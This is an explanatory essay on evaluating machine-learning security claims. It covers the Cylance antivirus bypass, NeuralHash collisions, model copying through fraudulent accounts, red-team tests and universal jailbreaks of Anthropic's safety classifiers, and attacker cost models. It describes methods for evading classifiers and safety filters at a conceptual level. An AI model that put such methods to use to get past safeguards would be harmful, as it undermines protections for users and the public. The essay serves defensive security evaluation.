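Cylance sold antivirus software with a neural network that ran on the customer's computer. The company had encrypted the model and made the program's code hard to read, but the software had to decrypt the model to use it. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber, who said they were not AI experts, used patents, public talks, the product's logs and the software itself to work out how it made decisions (*Cylance, I Kill You!*, 2019).

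The researchers found one simple change that made almost any malicious file look harmless. By their count, it worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. They had the whole model, but found the change by studying how it worked rather than by computing gradients. (The incident database that Apruzzese and colleagues searched now includes Skylight's article, though these attackers were researchers and not criminals.)

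Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, thought the difference hardly mattered. One skilled team had already done the difficult part, and CERT warned in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that even unsophisticated attackers could use the flaw.

Skylight announced the flaw on 18 July 2019, and Cylance released a fix on 21 July. On 7 September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight couldn't verify this. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop this bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left room for others.

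Skylight lists infrequent updates among the advantages of AI-based antivirus products, since a model can last for years without retraining. A secret learned from such a model may stay useful to attackers for just as long.

Apple's NeuralHash shows that a leak can help one kind of attacker much more than another. On 5 August 2021, Apple confirmed that it planned to compare photos on users' devices with a database of known abuse images (Snopes, *Did Apple Say It Would Scan iPhones for Child Sexual Abuse Imagery?*). NeuralHash would turn each photo into a 96-bit fingerprint, designed so that similar photos get similar fingerprints.

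Thirteen days later, a developer published a reconstruction of NeuralHash, taken from a version of the iPhone's operating system already in use. Within hours, according to press reports collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), someone else claimed to have made two different images with the same fingerprint.

Apple replied that this was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the one it would use, and that it had intended researchers to be able to inspect the algorithm. MacRumors reported in *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) that Apple was relying on a different secret, a private algorithm on its servers. Once an account had more than 30 matches, that algorithm would check the images again, and then people would look at them.

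In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted Apple's NeuralHash model from a Mac. They altered 10,000 ordinary images and made about 90% of them match an entry in a stand-in database of dog pictures. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (Bhatia and Meng, 2022) describes attacks that don't need the model's parameters.

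These discoveries were of limited use to someone trying to frame an innocent person, because the false matches would still have to get past the private algorithm. Apple said that algorithm was there to reject images altered for this purpose, in a passage quoted by the security blog Educated Guesswork. The blog argued in *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* that the discovery was unsurprising and changed little.

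But the private algorithm would examine only images that NeuralHash had already matched, so keeping it secret protected users against false accusations and did nothing to stop evasion. Someone hiding illegal images would only have to fool NeuralHash, and Struppek and colleagues showed that people could prevent matches as well as force them. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022, after objections that were mostly about privacy.

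### Models on a server

Owners can avoid Cylance's problem by keeping the model on their own servers, but its secrecy then depends on how they handle copies and queries. Copies can leak, as Kerckhoffs expected codebooks to. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

Attackers can learn a good deal from queries even if nobody leaks the weights. Eykholt and colleagues describe a test in which researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked their own malware detector, assuming it ran in the cloud. The researchers trained a substitute model on the detector's yes-or-no answers and used it to make malware that evaded the detector. Eykholt and colleagues examined this case and three others. In all but the Clearview AI leak, the attackers could query the model freely because its owner had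 designed the system to allow it.

Query limits on each account don't stop someone with enough money from copying a model. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its model Claude. The companies apparently wanted to copy Claude's abilities rather than get past its filters. Still, anyone who assumes outsiders can send only a few thousand queries should explain what would stop them from opening more accounts.

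### Safety classifiers around language models

AI companies now use classifiers to block dangerous requests to their language models and dangerous answers. The classifiers' weights stay on the companies' servers, but a huge number of people can send queries. Companies often test these classifiers by paying outsiders to attack them and counting the hours they spend.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of this kind on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws. The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a range of forbidden questions. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found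 a method that made the protected model answer most of the questions in as much detail as an unprotected one.

A result of zero successes still puts a limit on how easy success can be. If every hour of work has the same independent chance $p$ of producing a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding none in $n$ hours is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So 4,720 hours of testing implies, with 95% confidence, that testers like these should find at most one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. At the low end of the estimate, the limit is one per 1,080 hours.

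The calculation treats all hours as equal, but a hundred people who each spend 47 hours will probably try many of the same ideas, and may learn less than one expert who works for two years. The result also applies only to people with the testers' skills, tools and knowledge.

Anthropic opened an updated version to the public for a week in February 2025. It reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and that four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This result is consistent with the limit from the earlier test, though the system had changed since then.

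Outside experts have since become more involved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the 2025 system. HackerOne participants attacked it, and the British and American governments' AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI tested various versions. Anthropic also monitors its classifiers in real use, which a count of expert hours leaves out.

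Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. They needed ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours, still less than a working day, in another released six months later.

Hours of expert work are also a less stable measure than they seem. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues reported that people still outperformed automated attacks on language models, and that adapting an attack to a new defence took considerable human effort. A year later, researchers at the AI Security Institute published an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The only information it needed was whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. The attack also triggered a great many flags, so the researchers recommended that companies look for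 suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one separately.

### When expert work becomes cheap

Apruzzese and colleagues' explanation for the cheap tricks is economic: a real attacker chooses the cheapest method that works. By the same reasoning, attackers should change their methods when prices change. The cost of an attack is roughly

$$C = hw + qp + ba$$

where $h$ is the hours of skilled work at wage $w$, $q$ is the number of queries at price $p$, and $b$ is the number of accounts the owner closes, each of which costs $a$ to replace.

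In the invented example where only one pair of harmless additions could fool the malware detector, an outsider needed about 250,000 submissions and, at 20 blocked files per account, about 12,500 accounts. Suppose that accounts cost \$1 each, queries are free and the attack takes an expert 200 hours at \$100 an hour. If an AI agent can do the expert's work for \$200, the costs change as follows:

| Where the detector runs | Cost with a human expert | Cost with an AI agent |
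|---|---|---|
| On the company's server | \$32,500 | \$12,700 |
| On the attacker's own computer | \$20,000 | \$200 |

Cheaper labour cuts the cost by 61% in the first case and by 99% in the second, where there are no accounts to replace. AI agents should therefore lower the cost of attack most for models that companies ship to users, and for the 15.6% of systems in Grosse and colleagues' survey that allow unlimited queries. Skylight had expected to spend days or weeks analysing Cylance's decrypted model by hand. An agent could make such analysis affordable to people who would never have hired an expert.

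Automation has had this effect before. According to Biggio and Roli, phishing kits made stealthier attacks practical for people without much skill by automatically breaking into legitimate websites and hiding phishing pages there.

It is less clear how well agents can break a new defence by themselves, since the AutoAdvExBench results from early 2025 are out of date. But a criminal only needs an agent that can break the defence they are attacking.

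An owner who ruled out an attack in 2023 because it would take an expert a month should therefore reconsider it. A malware author with an AI agent, for example, may be able to take apart an antivirus program that used to require more work to study than evading it was worth. But some attackers who once seemed unrealistic remain so. A doctor with an agent still can't see the hospital's whole access log, and an outsider with one still can't query an intrusion detector open only to its owner's staff.

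## Matching the security claim to the test

The fact that a doctor can't see the whole access log matters if a hospital claims that its detector stops prying doctors, but not if it claims that no sequence of requests could fool the detector. The two claims need different tests, and some robustness claims don't involve an attacker at all.

### Attackers, accidents and people

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for testing a classifier's robustness. An evaluator may want to know whether the classifier will stop an attacker, how badly it could behave in an unpredictable environment, or how far machine learning still is from human abilities.

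When a defence is meant to stop an attacker, the right test depends on who that attacker is. Carlini and colleagues expect a spam filter whose attackers can't access the model to need a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. They still assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, but their checklist also requires a security defence to have a threat model that realistically describes some adversary. If the filter's owner claims only that outsiders can't evade it, the right test is a strong attack by a well-equipped outsider. A successful attack that uses the model's weights shows that the filter would be vulnerable if they leaked, but it doesn't refute the owner's claim.

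A car's vision system has to cope with glare, dirt and odd shadows whether or not anyone wants to attack it. Suppose it fails on one scene in a billion. The chance that a million random test scenes include a failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. Testers would need about three billion scenes for a 95% chance of seeing one. Someone who searches for failures deliberately may find one much sooner, and if a powerful search finds nothing, chance is unlikely to produce a failure either. The tester should have the weights for this purpose. Glare can ruin an image without any knowledge of the model, so withholding the weights would only weaken the search.

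A successful search is harder to interpret. It proves that some scene causes a failure, but if the failure depends on thousands of pixels having exact values, a car may never encounter it. The search must therefore be limited to changes that resemble what happens on roads. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing general-purpose defences against rotations, shifts and common kinds of image damage, as well as the usual small changes.

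Testing with full knowledge of the classifier also suits some comparisons with people. If a tiny change that no person would notice reliably causes a classifier to make mistakes, the classifier must work differently from a person's judgment, however the tester found the change. Comparing error rates is less fair, because nobody can compute a person's gradients. Carlini and colleagues mention evidence that people with limited time are also vulnerable to some adversarial examples. A fairer comparison would let the attacker see only the answers that the classifier and the person give.

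For all three purposes, Carlini and colleagues want testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who takes as long as needed to develop the best attack. Testers can still limit what this attacker knows. Without the spam filter's weights, for example, they can train dozens of substitute models and use every query the owner allows. They need to be as thorough when testing a claim about outsiders as when testing a white-box claim.

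### Writing down what the attacker knows

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) sets out a procedure for making these assumptions explicit. The designer imagines a particular attacker and describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. The description of knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the classifier's parameters and any feedback from the classifier. The designer then works out the attacker's best strategy, applies it to real data and measures the classifier's performance.

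They tried this on eight spam filters, made from two kinds of linear classifier and four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The filters did about equally well on ordinary email, so a designer who looked only at accuracy could have picked any of them. The simulated spammer knew the features and all the weights, and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each message. Against a linear filter, the best strategy is to start with the words that have the largest weights, adding those that make a message look legitimate and disguising those that make it look like spam.

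All eight filters eventually failed completely, after 30 to 50 changes per message, but some got worse much faster than others. A logistic regression filter with 20,000 words held up best at every number of changes. The white-box test was useful here even if no real spammer would have the weights, because the designer wanted to rank the filters rather than predict how much spam would get through. (A ranking against outsiders could still come out differently.)

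In another example from Biggio and colleagues, a door lock checks a person's face and fingerprint and combines the two scores. The attacker knows whom to impersonate and which features the lock checks, but not how it combines the scores, and gets no feedback. At a setting that normally accepts one impostor in 1,000, a perfect copy of the right person's face raised the attacker's chance of getting in to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint raised it to about 70%. They admit that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. Calling this attacker "black-box" would leave out the most important assumption, which is how well the attacker can fake a face or fingerprint.

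Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) use the same framework in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* and advise repeating the test at different levels of attacker knowledge. They did this for detectors of malicious PDF files. The attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, since removing them could break it. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector could almost always evade it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who knew only the features and the learning algorithm trained a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled, and succeeded only slightly less often.

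A company using this detector could truthfully claim that the weights are secret, but the paired results show that keeping them secret adds little protection. Neither test alone would have shown this. Biggio and colleagues accept that a system may depend on secrets if the designer can justify them well.

### An attacker who can repeat the training

An attacker may know more than a list of the model's features without knowing its weights. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) calls testing against such an attacker the translucent-box test. In this form of grey-box testing, the attacker knows the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the kind of training data, but not the parameters. The paper recommends running this test alongside a white-box test.

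Such an attacker can train as many substitutes as they can afford. Ge and colleagues object that testers usually make each adversarial example on only one, which makes a defence look better than it is. Their stronger test has four steps:

1. The tester trains 16 models in the same way, each from a different random start and on a random half of the data.
2. The tester designs adversarial examples that fool eight of the models at once.
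3. One of the other eight becomes the target. The tester tries each example on the remaining seven and keeps it only if it fools at least five.
4. The tester counts how many of the kept examples fool the target, then repeats the last two steps with each of the other seven models as the target.

Across nine kinds of model, adversarial examples made on eight substitute models transferred much more often than examples made on one, with the same size of perturbation. Checking the examples on the other models raised the transfer rate further.

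The final figure leaves out every example that failed the check. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 examples, 100 pass and 90 of those fool the target. The reported success rate is 90%, although only 9% of all the examples passed the check and fooled the target. The 90% figure suits a malware author who can prepare many disguises in private and needs one to work the first time. Someone who must get one particular image past a filter also needs to know how often any version of that image passes the check.

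Ge and colleagues also explain that the gap between the two tests measures how much protection comes from randomness in the training, which acts as a key. Without that randomness, an attacker who repeated the training would get the same model as one who had the weights, so the defence would do equally well against both. Carlini and Wagner had found that the randomness gave MagNet almost no protection.

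### Which knowledge can replace which

In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) sort an attacker's information into four categories and rank items by what the attacker can derive from them. An attacker with the weights can compute the model's scores for any input, and one with the scores can read off the label, but an attacker generally can't work backward from labels to scores or from scores to weights.

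| Category | What the attacker may have |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights, which are worth more than query access to scores, which is worth more than query access to labels. Separately, the exact architecture is worth more than a list of possible ones |
| Data | Any combination of the real training data, other data from the same source and unrelated data |
| Training | The exact procedure, or only facts about it, such as what it minimised |
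| Defence | The defence and its parameters, then the defence alone, then a list of possible defences |

An evaluator can't use this ranking to compare an attacker who has only labels with one who has only the training data, since neither attacker can derive what the other has. The evaluator has to measure which is more dangerous.

Listing the items also reveals assumptions that a label leaves out. Fenaux and Kerschbaum examine a well-known study of adversarial training, in which an attack labelled "black-box" used an independently trained copy of the target. By their account, this attacker knew the architecture, the training data, the original training procedure and the defence. They found that most of the transfer attacks they examined relied on an unstated assumption that the attacker knew the training procedure.

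They then compared published results from 2022 onwards on undefended image classifiers. On small colour photographs, the best attack that used the model's weights succeeded 99.96% of the time. The best transfer attack, which used the training data and some knowledge of how the model was trained, succeeded 92.6% of the time. On ImageNet, the best transfer attack succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with about 96% to 100% for attacks that used the weights. An attacker who knows the data and the training can therefore do nearly as well without the model. A transfer attack that used unrelated data succeeded only 47% of the time on small colour photographs, though this was tested on only one custom-built model.

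These comparisons are rough, because the attacks came from different papers, with different targets and different limits on how much the input could change. Fenaux and Kerschbaum report that transfer attacks on defended models did about as well as attacks with the weights, but the targets were different, so the result is less alarming than it looks. The transfer test included one model with standard adversarial training, and the attack raised its error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. Attacks with the weights raised the average error rate of a dozen other defended models from 12.5% to about 42%. Keeping the weights secret seems to protect a robust model more than an undefended one, as in Djilani and colleagues' benchmark.

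A company that wants to rely on secret weights should also say whether its training data is secret. If a malware detector was trained on a public collection of files, outsiders have much of what they need to build a good substitute model.

### Official guidance

The American standards agency NIST (2025) has a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, but its labels don't quite match those in the research. NIST's white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data. NIST classes an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data as grey-box, whereas Carlini and colleagues would call the same attacker white-box. A security claim can avoid this confusion by listing what the attacker had access to.

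According to NIST, the main reason for white-box analysis is to test a system against worst-case attackers and to evaluate possible defences. It calls black-box attacks "the most practical" because they need only the access that ordinary users have. NIST doesn't say which kind of test a product has to pass. It does warn that developers adopt many defences that seem to work but are unproven, and that new attacks may defeat them, so test results should include the date of the test.

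*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers a narrower subject, the safeguards that stop people from misusing advanced AI models. It recommends that developers first state their assumptions, what their safeguards must prevent and whom the safeguards are meant to stop. Developers should then list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests and explain why all this is enough. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or review it.

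This process lets the developer choose the level of attacker knowledge, but the developer must state and defend that choice. Developers can also withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the people involved, and UK AISI suggests publishing the final justification, with parts removed if necessary. The process doesn't cover protection against model theft, so a developer who shows that safeguards stop misuse through a website still needs a separate argument that nobody will steal the weights and run the model without those safeguards.

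### How a leak can change the ranking

An owner who has results both with and without a secret can combine them. Take two invented defences for a malware detector. Defence A relies heavily on a secret, and defence B hardly at all:

| | Malware that gets through while the secret is safe | Malware that gets through after a leak | Average if 20% of attacks come after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 100% | 24% |
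| Defence B | 30% | 40% | 32% |

If $p$ is the probability that the secret has leaked by the time an attack arrives, the expected failure rates are

$$F_A = 0.05(1-p) + 1.00p = 0.05 + 0.95p$$
$$F_B = 0.30(1-p) + 0.40p = 0.30 + 0.10p$$

The two are equal when $0.85p = 0.25$, which gives $p \approx 0.29$. Defence A is better below that probability and defence B above it. An evaluator who ran only the white-box test would have chosen B, and one who ran only the test with outsiders would have chosen A.

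The probability of a leak is hard to estimate because companies don't always notice or announce leaks, and an attacker who copies the model through queries may leave no sign. But the owner only needs to judge whether the probability is clearly above or below 29%, and a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation.

The calculation also assumes that attackers don't change their behaviour after a leak, but real attackers choose when to attack. Suppose the secret is out for 20% of the year, and malware authors send five times as many files per day once it leaks. More than half of the year's attacks then come after the leak, and the failure rates become 58% for A and 36% for B. The two defences would fail equally often if the daily number of attacks rose by only two-thirds after the leak.

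How quickly the owner can replace the secret matters just as much. With one leak a year and a steady attack rate, A remains the better choice if the owner notices the leak and replaces the secret within about 107 days. If attacks increase fivefold after the leak, that limit falls to 28 days.

An average also doesn't show how much damage a single bad week could do. An owner whose customers could lose everything in one outbreak might prefer B, whose failure rate never exceeds 40%, even when A has the better average. A's 5% failure rate may also be too low because the test attack was weak, a problem called obscurity to an attack. If outsiders could get 20% of malware past A, its average failure rate with a 20% chance of a leak would be 36%, and B would be the better choice.

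### What a claim should state

A security claim that relies on a secret should give readers enough to do this calculation themselves. For a detector like defence A, it might contain the following:

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What is secret | The weights. Attackers may know the features, the training data, the training algorithm and the defence |
| Why it stays secret | The model runs only on the company's servers, six employees can copy it, and each account closes after 20 blocked files |
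| Results with and without the secret | Testers without the weights got 5% of malware through, and testers with them got 100% through |
| How fast the owner can replace it | Retraining takes nine days, and 70% of the old disguises still work on the new model |
| Effort spent on attack | Two experts worked for three weeks on the final version, with 50 substitute models and 200,000 queries |

Figures for the hours and queries spent on an attack are more informative if the testers also show that extra effort had stopped helping. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't make an attack more successful, and plotting the attack's success rate against the size of the permitted changes until the rate reaches 100%. They also recommend reporting the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

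A company that expects its classifier to stay secret has to give a reason that covers copying as well as theft. The company in the example should therefore also say what limits the number of accounts an attacker can open, or give its testers the same number.

The entry on replacement should include a test of old attacks on the new version, as in the example. There, the retrained detector still lets through 70% of attackers' old disguises, which is worse than defence B after a leak. Without this test, nine days would seem safe because it is well below the 28-day limit.
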